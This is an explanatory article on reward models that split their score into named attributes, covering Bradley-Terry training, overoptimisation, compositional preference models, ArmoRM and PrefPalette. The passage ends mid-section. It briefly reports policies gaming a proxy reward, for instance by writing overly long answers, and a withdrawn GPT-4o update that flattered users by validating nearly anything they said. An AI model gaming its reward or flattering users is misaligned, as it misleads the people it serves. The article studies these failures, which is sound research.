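# Reward models that explain their judgements through interpretable attributes

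## What a reward model scores, and what an attribute explanation adds

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that answer. Some researchers call it a preference model. Developers of chat assistants use reward models late in training, when a language model can already write fluent text, to teach it to write answers that people prefer. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models as the component that learns such hard-to-specify goals from people's choices.

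A reward model gives an answer a numerical score without reasons. Some newer designs split the score into attributes, properties of an answer that a person can name and recognise, such as politeness or factual accuracy. Each attribute has a detector, which measures how strongly an answer shows it, and a weight, which sets how much the attribute counts towards the score. What a reader can learn from this split depends on what the plain score is and how developers use it.

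### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label that records which of them an annotator preferred. To get from labels to scores, most reward models use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. For a prompt x, answers A and B, and a score r:

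$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

A reward model is usually a language model with a different output layer. Lambert describes the standard construction, in which developers attach a small linear layer that reads the language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer at the last token and outputs a single number. The underlying language model is called the backbone. During training, the model scores both answers in a pair, and the formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability for the answer the annotator chose. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.05 when the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.95, and 1.17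 when it gives 0.31, so the network learns mostly from the pairs it gets wrong.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change any probability, so training never fixes an absolute level. A score of 4.1 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a higher score doesn't mean that an answer about tax law is better than one about gardening. An explanation needs to account for the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

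### From the score to a policy

The policy is the language model that writes the answers. Developers can make its output score well without touching it: best-of-n selection draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one. Or they can change the policy by reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

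$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here π is the policy in training and π_start is the policy before reinforcement learning began. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from π_start. The penalty helps preserve abilities from earlier training.

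Best-of-n selection also moves the distribution of answers, by a distance of ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and only about 10 for n = 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning moves the distribution much further for the same improvement, so this distance is a poor way to compare the two methods.

### Held-out accuracy

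Researchers usually test a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing gets 50 per cent, and the ceiling is often well below 100 because people disagree about which answer is better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, reports that the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time when picking the best of four texts, where chance would give 25. They agreed with their hired labellers 38 per cent of the time on one task and 46 per cent on another.

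A simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) illustrates how low the ceiling can be. It used a large reward model in place of human judges and drew labels at random from the model's Bradley-Terry probabilities. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6 per cent favoured the response that the model had scored lower. A reward model that copied the large model's ranking perfectly would therefore have matched only about two thirds of the labels.

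Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *RewardBench 2* that a reward model's accuracy is necessary for training a good policy but not sufficient. Their benchmark uses mostly unseen human prompts, generally with four answers each, one of them right. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection. But in reinforcement learning runs with 17 reward models, suitably matched reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and several high scorers did badly because they descended from a different base model than the policy.

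One reason, according to Razin and colleagues, is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to write, reinforcement learning has almost no gradient to follow, even if every ranking is correct. They prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. Small gaps don't affect best-of-n selection, because it uses only the order.

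### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means optimising a policy so far against a reward model's score that its answers get worse by the standard the score was meant to represent. Measuring this with human judges would have required an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimised policies against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gold score fits the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL distance, and peaks at d = α/(2β).

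Simple random error in the proxy wouldn't explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Then part of every gain in the proxy comes from selecting for lucky noise, but the rest is real (half of it, if reward and noise vary equally), so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise doesn't fit these assumptions or there is some other failure. A systematic error could explain the fall, and the standard example is a bias towards length. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes policies that write longer than necessary because the reward model favours length regardless of quality. Length can't be the only cause, though, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization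 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that correcting for length did not remove overoptimisation in methods that train no separate reward model.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL distance. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds no benefit and risks damage. Their experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a five-hundredfold increase that raises the square root of log M by only about 40 per cent. Both this study and that of Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human judges, so the finding that gains rise and then fall with optimisation is better established than any particular turning point.

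One public case was an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that validated nearly anything users told it. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it on 28 April, according to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of the course that accompanies his textbook. During reinforcement learning, one added reward signal had outweighed the primary ones. Lambert notes that offline benchmarks looked good and testers preferred the new version in side-by-side trials, though expert testers reported that it "felt off".

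### What one number leaves out

A reward model's total score can rise without showing which factor raised it. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists these factors as helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and the labelling interface. Some of what goes into the score is annotator error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer. The resulting label looks the same as one that rewards knowledge.

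The score also hides disagreement between annotators. Suppose six annotators in ten firmly prefer short answers and the other four firmly prefer long ones. On a pair that differs only in length, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is 0.41 in favour of the short answer. The gap is also 0.41 if every annotator has the same slight preference and picks the short answer six times in ten. A policy trained on this score gets the same push towards brevity in both cases, which is harmless if everyone's preference is mild but wrong for four people in ten if annotators are divided.

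### The score as a weighted sum

Attribute-based designs write the score out as a sum:

$$r(x,y,u)=\sum_k w_k(x,u)\; a_k(x,y)$$

The attribute score a_k(x,y) measures how strongly answer y shows attribute k, and comes from a detector, which may be a prompted language model or a trained classifier. The attribute weight w_k(x,u) is how much that attribute counts for prompt x and user u. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) puts a weighted sum of attribute scores inside the Bradley-Terry formula and interprets each fitted weight as the importance of its attribute. These weights are the same for all prompts and users. Wang and colleagues let the weights vary with the prompt, reasoning that safety should count heavily when a prompt could elicit a dangerous answer and much less when it is a request for help with mathematics. Including u in w_k(x,u)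 lets the weights also vary by user.

For example, a reward model might score two answers on three attributes, each from 0 to 1. Answer A is long-winded but slightly more accurate than Answer B, which is short.

| Attribute | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.60 |
| Brevity | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.35 |
| Warmth | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
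| Total | | 3.30 | 3.05 | +0.25 |

A lead of 0.25 gives A a 0.56 probability of being preferred. A reader can inspect the detector (does this answer deserve 0.9 for correctness?), the weight (should correctness count six times as much as brevity?) and the contribution. For a single answer, an attribute's contribution is its weight times its score. For a comparison, it is the difference between the two answers' products, and only this difference affects which answer wins. Warmth, for example, has no effect on the result because it adds 0.5 to both totals, even though that is more than brevity adds to either.

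If the weight on brevity rises from 0.5 to 2 and nothing else changes, the totals become 3.6 for A and 4.4 for B. The probability that A is preferred drops to 0.31, and the less correct answer scores higher. The order flips once the weight on brevity passes about 0.86, where B's advantage in brevity cancels A's advantage in correctness.

Weights are comparable only if the detectors share a scale. If brevity is scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of 0.05 has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on the original scale. Go and colleagues therefore rescale every attribute to the same average and spread before they fit the weights.

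### Explaining, auditing and adapting

Wang and colleagues motivate their design with a hypothetical score based 40 per cent on an answer's helpfulness and 60 per cent on its length. Someone who saw that split could recognise that it differs from how people judge, and change the score to depend on helpfulness alone. The example combines three separate aims (explaining a score, auditing a reward model and adapting it), and a design can succeed at one but fail at another.

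An explanation of a score tells the reader why one answer beat another. In the table, A won on correctness despite its length. Such an explanation should be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it identifies what actually produced the decision. In a purely additive model, the contributions always add up to the lead, but that doesn't guarantee that the number labelled "correctness" measures correctness. A detector that responded to a confident tone could produce the same table.

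An auditor examines the reward model over many prompts, preferably before anyone trains a policy on it. A single explanation is weak evidence, since a long answer is sometimes the better one. The auditor also has to work out which attribute optimisation will change most, which may not be the one with the largest weight. Under the original weights, correctness counts six times as much as brevity. But a policy that already writes answers like A can gain at most 0.3 in reward from correctness, because A already scores 0.9 out of 1 on it, and up to 0.4 from brevity. If shortening an answer is also easier than improving it, training will probably shorten answers first.

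Adapting a reward model means changing its weights to suit a particular user, and it succeeds if that person then gets answers they prefer. A developer could do this without any explanation, by fitting an unlabelled list of numbers that nobody can interpret to each user's past choices. Readable weights, meanwhile, can serve a person badly, because the attributes are summed, so a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. With a weight of 2 on brevity, B's advantage in shortness adds 1.4 points, the same as a 0.47 advantage in correctness. A user who asked only for shorter answers has therefore also agreed, probably without noticing, to accept an answer as short as B that is nearly half the scale less correct.

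## Named attributes with trained or prompted detectors

The table on correctness and brevity used invented weights and scores, but a working reward model needs a way to produce both. In 2023, Go and colleagues built what they called a compositional preference model by asking a language model a list of questions about each answer, then using a small regression to weight the questions. A year later, Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which learns its attribute scores from ratings and computes new weights for each prompt. Newer reward models have surpassed both in accuracy, but these two remain the clearest examples of a reward model built on a list of attributes chosen in advance.

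### Thirteen questions to a language model

Eight of the 13 questions are about merits: whether the answer is helpful, specific, factually correct, relevant, easy to understand, readable and detailed enough, and whether it shows an understanding of what the user wanted. The other five are about faults: bias, repetition, excessive length, and failure to consider the user's context or individual preferences. Each question goes to the language model in a separate prompt, along with the conversation and an instruction to reply with only a number from 1 to 10. A 10 is the best score even for faults, so an unbiased answer should get a 10 for bias.

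Prompted detectors need no training. The wording of the question defines the attribute, so anyone can change the definition by rewriting the question. Go and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller open model with 3 billion parameters, as detectors. They also added answer length as a fourteenth attribute.

To find the weights, they took 20,000 examples from each of two public datasets: HH-RLHF, which compares assistant replies, and SHP, which compares replies to Reddit posts. For each preference pair, they subtracted one answer's rescaled attribute scores from the other's. They then fitted a logistic regression with only 14 weights, one per attribute, to predict the annotator's choice from these differences. A penalty on large weights discourages the regression from giving much weight to attributes that add little to the prediction.

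Every attribute has the same spread after rescaling, so the weights can be interpreted directly. If an answer scores one standard deviation higher than the other on an attribute with weight w and the same on all other attributes, its odds of being preferred are e^w to 1. A weight of 0.25 gives odds of about 1.28 to 1, or a probability of 0.56.

### How the compositional model performed

A model with 14 adjustable numbers has little capacity to memorise chance patterns in its training data. To check this, Go and colleagues trained two models by the same method on separate halves of 10,000 pairs. They had one model pick the best of n answers, then compared the scores both models gave that answer. If the answer scored highly because of quirks in the first model's training data, the second model will score it lower, and the gap will widen as n grows. The gap widened much less for the compositional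 models than for a standard reward model built on the same Flan-T5-XL. In tests with smaller training sets, the compositional models reached stable agreement at about 500 pairs. Agreement is a weak test, though, because two models that rewarded only length would agree perfectly.

The overoptimisation test is better evidence of whether the score tracks response quality. Go and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, using an existing reward model as the "gold" standard and compositional and standard preference models as proxies. They measured whether the average gold score kept rising with the average proxy score as n increased. On HH-RLHF, the rank correlation was 0.926 for the Flan-T5 compositional model and 0.665 for the standard one. On SHP, it was 0.928 against 0.057, so selecting harder on the standard proxy had almost no consistent relation to the gold score. The GPT-3.5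 compositional model reached 0.997 on HH-RLHF and 0.981 on SHP, but computing costs limited its runs to n = 16, while the others went up to 256.

In the last test, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers written by a Flan-T5 model, and Claude 2 alone judged whether the pick was better than a random answer from the same 16. The table shows how often the pick won.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
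|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Reference model with more training data | 0.829 | 0.619 |

The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single trial and the others from ten. On SHP, the gap between the Flan-T5 compositional model and the standard one is well within the margin of error. The judging also favours the compositional model, because its questions cover helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, the four qualities the judge was instructed to rate.

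The reference model in the bottom row is an ordinary reward model that gives one unexplained score. Trained on a larger collection of preference data, it beat both compositional models on HH-RLHF. The standard model's 0.588 therefore reflects its small training set more than a general weakness of single scores, as Go and colleagues also suspect. Their detectors could draw on the language model's existing knowledge, whereas the standard model had to learn what a good answer is mostly from the pairs.

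About three quarters of the advantage over the standard model came from asking a language model for one overall opinion. With the Flan-T5 list cut down to the single question about helpfulness, the win rate was still 0.707. The other 13 attributes added 0.035, roughly one standard error, and a list of six did slightly better than the full list. The reason to use the full list therefore has to be what people can learn from it.

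### What the fitted weights reveal

The two detectors produced these weights on HH-RLHF, from the same questions and the same annotators' choices:

| Attribute | GPT-3.5 detector | Flan-T5 detector |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Freedom from bias | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

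The weights for detail and factuality are stable across the two detectors, but others are not. Attention to context has the largest weight with Flan-T5 and almost none with GPT-3.5, while the weight for readability is negative with Flan-T5 and positive with GPT-3.5. Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent apart from a few attributes, but those few include the top attribute in each column. Someone who saw only the Flan-T5 column might conclude that annotators want context considered and don't care for readable answers, and the GPT-3.5 column would contradict both conclusions.

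Most of the attributes correlate positively with one another, which probably accounts for much of this. If helpful answers nearly always attend to context too, the regression can shift weight from one attribute to the other with little effect on its predictions. Which attribute gets the weight may then depend on which detector is less noisy. A fitted weight therefore depends on the annotators, the detector and the other attributes on the list. In a rewording test, GPT-3.5 paraphrased all 13 questions and the win rate stayed about the same (0.717), but the weights could still have been quite different.

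The attribute scores are more useful for tracking the effects of optimisation. As n rose in best-of-n selection, readability increased less than detail and attention to context did. An auditor can use the scores to measure what a policy will drift towards, without having to trust the weights.

### Ratings in place of questions

Many preference datasets start as ratings, say from 1 to 5, which their makers then convert to pairs. The conversion discards the size of the difference between ratings, so a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. To keep this information, Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM on the ratings directly.

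Its backbone is an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. Wang and colleagues left the backbone as it was and fitted a single linear layer to its internal representation of the prompt and answer. The layer outputs 19 numbers, one per attribute, and training minimises the squared difference between each number and the rating. This is ordinary linear regression, and it ran on a CPU. The ratings came from eight datasets:

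| Dataset | Rated examples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safety |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability of code |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | one general score |
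| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | one judge's score |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | shares UltraFeedback's instruction following |

About 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, which is nearly seven times larger. Because the raters and their instructions differed, Wang and colleagues kept near-duplicate attributes separate, so helpfulness appears twice. They converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Each example has ratings only for its own dataset's attributes, and the regression skips missing ratings. The code attributes were therefore fitted only on code, but the finished layer also returns scores such as code complexity for text that contains no code.

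A trained detector takes less compute to run than prompted questions. ArmoRM gets all 19 scores in one pass through the backbone, while the compositional model needs 13 separate calls to a language model. But adding an attribute to a trained detector requires thousands of new ratings instead of a new question. The meaning of "correctness" also depends on how the raters applied that label, which is harder to inspect than the wording of a question.

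### The verbosity correction

Most of the 19 scores turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, so any positive combination of them would favour long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They choose each λ_i so that the corrected score has zero Spearman correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Spearman's coefficient compares rankings, but the idea is the same as with the ordinary correlation coefficient, where λ_i would be the slope of a regression of attribute i on verbosity. Suppose helpfulness rises by 0.6 on average for each unit of verbosity, so that λ is 0.6. A long answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity has its helpfulness score corrected to 0.26. A shorter answer that scores 0.7 and 0.4 drops only to 0.46, so it now ranks higher.

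The correction is guaranteed only on average over one dataset, so the correlation can return on other prompts or on answers from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. It also can't separate padding from length that an answer needs. A complete set of assembly instructions loses points for its length just as a rambling one does, and the helpfulness score has to offset the penalty. "Verbosity" here is also a predicted rating with its own errors, not a word count.

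### A gating network sets the weights

The weights come from a gating network, a small neural network with three hidden layers that reads the backbone's representation of the prompt alone. It outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. Writing g_i for these weights, the final score is

$$R=\sum_i g_i\,r'_i=\sum_i g_i\,r_i-\Big(\sum_i g_i\lambda_i\Big)r_{\text{verbose}}$$

The second form shows how verbosity can count against an answer even though the gating network never outputs a negative weight. The network doesn't take the answer as input, so two answers to the same prompt get the same weights, and the contributions still add up to one answer's lead over the other.

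Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets with the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping the backbone and the 19 detectors fixed. The overall score is a weighted average of scores that lie mostly between 0 and 1, so the gaps between answers are small, and even a gap of 1 would give a probability of only 0.73 that the preferred answer wins. They therefore also trained a multiplier for the gap, which starts at 100. At that value, a gap of 0.03 gives a probability of 0.95.

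ArmoRM was tested on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs in five categories, the last of which has half the weight of the others. A version with fixed weights was also trained in the same setup, so the effect of the attributes can be separated from that of the gating network.

| | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
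| 19 attributes, fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| 19 attributes, gating network | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

The full model scored 5.4 points higher than its backbone and came within 0.3 points of a reward model with 340 billion parameters. It also beat a model built on the same Llama-3 8B base that compares two answers directly and scored 85.7. Letting the weights vary accounted for 4.1 of the 5.4 points. Compared with fixed weights, it raised the Chat Hard score by 14.5 points and the Safety score by only 2, and slightly lowered the score on easy chat. The Safety gain was small even though the argument for varying the weights was that safety should count heavily on dangerous prompts.

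### ArmoRM on later benchmarks

ArmoRM topped RewardBench when it came out, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which includes it in a study of social bias. By September 2025 it had fallen to 24th place in the ranking that *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reproduces.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares ArmoRM with newer models on seven benchmarks. ArmoRM averages 67.4, about level with several single-score models of its own generation, while the best model averages 88.6. On RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25 per cent, ArmoRM scores 66.5 and the best model 86.5. The best model is the same size as ArmoRM but is a plain Bradley-Terry model with no attributes. Its advantage seems to come from training on more than 26 million carefully filtered preference pairs.

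One of the seven benchmarks, RM-Bench, is directly relevant to the verbosity correction because it varies the style of the right and wrong answers. ArmoRM gets 80.4 per cent on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it gets 55.8 per cent, only slightly better than guessing. Several other models dropped further, one from 92.4 to 45.5, so the correction may have helped, but ArmoRM remains quite sensitive to style. The top model gets 93.5 on the hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) still includes the same comparison.

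Some stronger systems still use named criteria. In its first stage of labelling, *Skywork-Reward-V2* had a language model list the qualities a user would want in the answer for each pair, along with a guideline for judging it. Human annotators checked and edited these notes for the pairs they labelled themselves. The attributes guided the labels, but the reward model trained on those labels gives a single score. Other researchers use criteria in the scoring itself. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 63.2 for its rubric-based model on a writing benchmark that none of the compared models had trained on, against 59.8 for a strong reasoning reward model.

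### Fixed and prompt-dependent weights

The compositional model applies the same 14 weights to every prompt, so anyone can read them and know its rule. As with the two detectors, though, knowing the rule is different from knowing what people value. Because the weights are fixed, a weight on detail that suits most questions will be wrong for a user who wants a yes or a no.

ArmoRM has no such card because its weights depend on the prompt. An auditor has to pick a prompt before checking how much verbosity affects the score. Averaging the weights over many prompts gives a summary, but an attribute's positive weights on some prompts can cancel its negative weights on others.

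Reading the weights case by case doesn't always work, because some of them make no sense for the prompt. In *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, the documentation for the released model, Wang and colleagues list the three largest weights for a request for synonyms of "beautiful". After the verbosity correction, these are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. The negative weight on verbosity is reasonable for such a request, but the weight on code complexity is not, since a list of synonyms contains no code.

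This can happen because the gating network learned whichever weights best predicted people's choices, and the loss did not penalise absurd weights. The code-complexity detector had no rated examples outside code, but it still outputs a number on a vocabulary question. That number may track some quality that people like in short lists. If so, the weight helps predict their choices, but "code complexity" is the wrong name for what the detector is measuring. The detectors for familiar attributes did better on the same prompt. On a scale from 0 to 4, annotators had given one answer 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness and 4 for coherence, and ArmoRM predicted 2.8, 2.9 and 3.5.

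### Who chooses the list

Go and colleagues wrote their own list of 13 attributes, which they used for both assistant conversations and Reddit replies. They wanted the attributes to be diverse enough to cover what people prefer, without too much overlap. They thought language models might eventually find the attributes themselves. ArmoRM's 19 attributes are the ones that the makers of eight datasets had decided to collect ratings for. Nobody designed the list as a whole, so five attributes concern code, while warmth, humour and political balance don't appear.

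An attribute outside the list can still affect the weights inside it. Suppose annotators like warm answers and don't care about length, but warm answers tend to be longer. If warmth is missing from the list, length will stand in for it. In a linear regression, with both attributes rescaled to the same spread, the weight on length becomes

$$\text{fitted weight on length} = w_{\text{length}} + \delta\, w_{\text{warmth}}$$

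where δ is the average increase in warmth for each unit of length. With a true weight of 0 on length, 1 on warmth and a δ of 0.4, length gets a weight of 0.4. (In a logistic regression this holds only roughly.) The model will predict choices fairly well, and its explanation will be that people like long answers. A policy trained on it will learn to write at length, with no particular reason to be warm.

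A longer list of attributes leaves out less but adds overlap, and overlap made the compositional model's weights so unstable. Broad attributes make the overlap worse. Four of ArmoRM's 19 attributes are general verdicts on the answer, and two more are called helpfulness. These may well improve accuracy, but saying that one answer won on "overall quality" doesn't explain why it was better.

### When a rating measures general approval

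A score for a narrow attribute can end up reflecting an overall opinion of the answer, because raters who like an answer tend to mark it up on everything. Psychologists call this the halo effect. The example scores that Go and colleagues report for the GPT-3.5 detectors seem to show it clearly. One reply correctly attributes the Mona Lisa to Leonardo da Vinci and scores 0.88 standard deviations above average for readability. Another calls it a 16th-century portrait by Gian Lorenzo Bernini and scores 1.04 below average, though it is just as easy to read. The false attribution apparently lowered its readability score by nearly two standard deviations. The effect can also work in an answer's favour. A third, fairly long reply credits the painting to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" of the late 18th century and gets an above-average score for factuality.

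A weighted sum magnifies the problem. Suppose each of 13 attribute scores has a variance of 1, half from general approval and half specific to the attribute and independent of the rest. If every weight is 1, the approval parts reinforce each other while the specific parts partly cancel. Approval then contributes 13² × 0.5 = 84.5 to the variance of the total, and the specific parts contribute 13 × 0.5 = 6.5. Approval therefore accounts for 93 per cent of the variance in the final score, though it accounts for only half the variance in each attribute score. This would fit with the single helpfulness question doing nearly as well as the whole list.

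ArmoRM has an additional reason to be prone to this. Its 19 detectors all use the same frozen representation, which the backbone learned by predicting which answer people prefer. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) gives an idea of what that training adds by comparing the backbone with the ordinary chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On its benchmark, the backbone predicts verbosity with 62.9 per cent accuracy, against 54.2 for the chat model, and correctness with 44.9 per cent, against 42.4. If preference training made verbosity much easier to predict but correctness only slightly easier, a regression on the correctness ratings will probably rely on whatever signs of a well-liked answer the representation contains.

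High accuracy on the ratings wouldn't reveal any of this, because the ratings themselves contain the halo effect. A better check is to change one thing at a time, such as the painter's name, and see whether the readability score changes. PrefPalette, a later system, applies the same idea in training by teaching its detectors from rewritten texts.

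## PrefPalette: attribute weights for online communities

PrefPalette, presented by Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, predicts which of two Reddit comments did better in users' up and down votes. Its attribute detectors learn from several versions of the same comment, which a large language model has written to differ in one attribute. For each subreddit (topic forum), PrefPalette also produces a set of attribute weights, which Li and colleagues interpret as a profile of what that community values.

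PrefPalette uses 19 attributes. Nine are norms of style: supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour, formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness and empathy. The other ten come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

### Rewriting a comment at five levels

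For each attribute, Li and colleagues took 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits and had the large model rewrite every comment at five levels, from very little of the attribute to a great deal. This produced 340,000 texts per attribute. Any two versions of the same comment form a training pair, so each comment yields ten pairs, for a total of 680,000 per attribute. They call this step counterfactual attribute synthesis because each version is a guess at how the comment would have read with more or less of the attribute.

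A detector is a small language model with 1 billion parameters that learns to put the versions in order. If s_i is its score for attribute i, y⁺ the version with more of the attribute and y⁻ the version with less, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\sigma\big(s_i(y^{+})-s_i(y^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with "more supportive" in place of "preferred".

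The method should weaken the halo effect, because both texts in a pair start from the same comment, so recognising popular opinions or true facts does little to help a detector tell them apart. But this depends on the quality of the rewriting. In one published example, based on a comment about a rarely discussed symptom, the least supportive version is a long rant, the middle one is two flat sentences, and the most supportive one opens with "omg" and gushes. The versions differ in length, formality and emotion as well as support, so a detector could learn to treat gushing as a sign of support.

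The detectors put rewrites held back from training in the right order between 98.4 and 100 per cent of the time. This shows that they recognise sarcasm or tradition as the large model writes it, which may not be what readers would recognise in a real comment. An earlier system, *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024), trained detectors for several of the same norms on pairs of comments that GPT-4 had labelled, and these scored lower when compared with human judgements. Their average F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, ranged from 74 to 83 per cent across topics. The human annotators agreed with one another only moderately. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate PrefPalette's learned attribute dimensions directly with human annotators.

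### Attention over hidden states

ArmoRM multiplies each attribute score by a weight. PrefPalette instead uses each detector's hidden state, the long list of numbers from which the detector calculates its score. An attention mechanism, a small learned function that decides how much each input should count, compares each hidden state with the preference model's own representation of the post and comment:

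$$e_i=\mathbf{w}_3^{\top}\tanh(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{h}_i+\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_1)+b_2,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{e_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{19}e^{e_k}}$$

Here **h**_i is the hidden state of detector i and **h** is the preference model's representation. Training sets the matrices **W**₁ and **W**₂, the vectors **w**₃ and **b**₁, and the number b₂. The second formula, a softmax, turns the 19 values of e_i into positive weights α_i that add up to 1. The model then adds the weighted hidden states to its own representation and converts the result to a score:

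$$P=\mathbf{w}_p^{\top}\Big(\mathbf{h}+\gamma\sum_i\alpha_i\mathbf{h}_i\Big)+b_p=\mathbf{w}_p^{\top}\mathbf{h}+\gamma\sum_i\alpha_i\,\mathbf{w}_p^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i+b_p$$

The number γ starts at 0.5, and training adjusts it. The preference model itself learns from pairs of comments, again with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The expanded form shows why α_i alone is a poor summary of an attribute's effect. The first term, **w**_p^⊤**h**, bypasses the attributes. In the second, α_i is always positive, so the sign comes from **w**_p^⊤**h**_i. Suppose γ is 0.5, and one community loves sarcasm while another hates it, but both give it a weight of 0.3. If **w**_p^⊤**h**_i is 2 in the first community and −2 in the second, sarcasm adds 0.3 to a comment's score in the first and subtracts 0.3 in the second. The weights would not show this difference, which is one reason to prefer contributions to weights as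 explanations.

A hidden state also contains far more information than the detector's score. The detector processes the whole comment, and its training only ensured that the score computed from the hidden state ranks rewrites correctly. A large weight on the humour detector may therefore mean that humour matters, or that this detector's hidden state happens to encode something else that predicts votes.

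### Accuracy on 45 communities

To train the preference model, Li and colleagues collected 10,000 pairs of comments per subreddit from 2022, about 6.8 million in all. One comment in each pair had more upvotes than the other. They report results for 45 communities, and a few appear below with the average. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the more upvoted comment.

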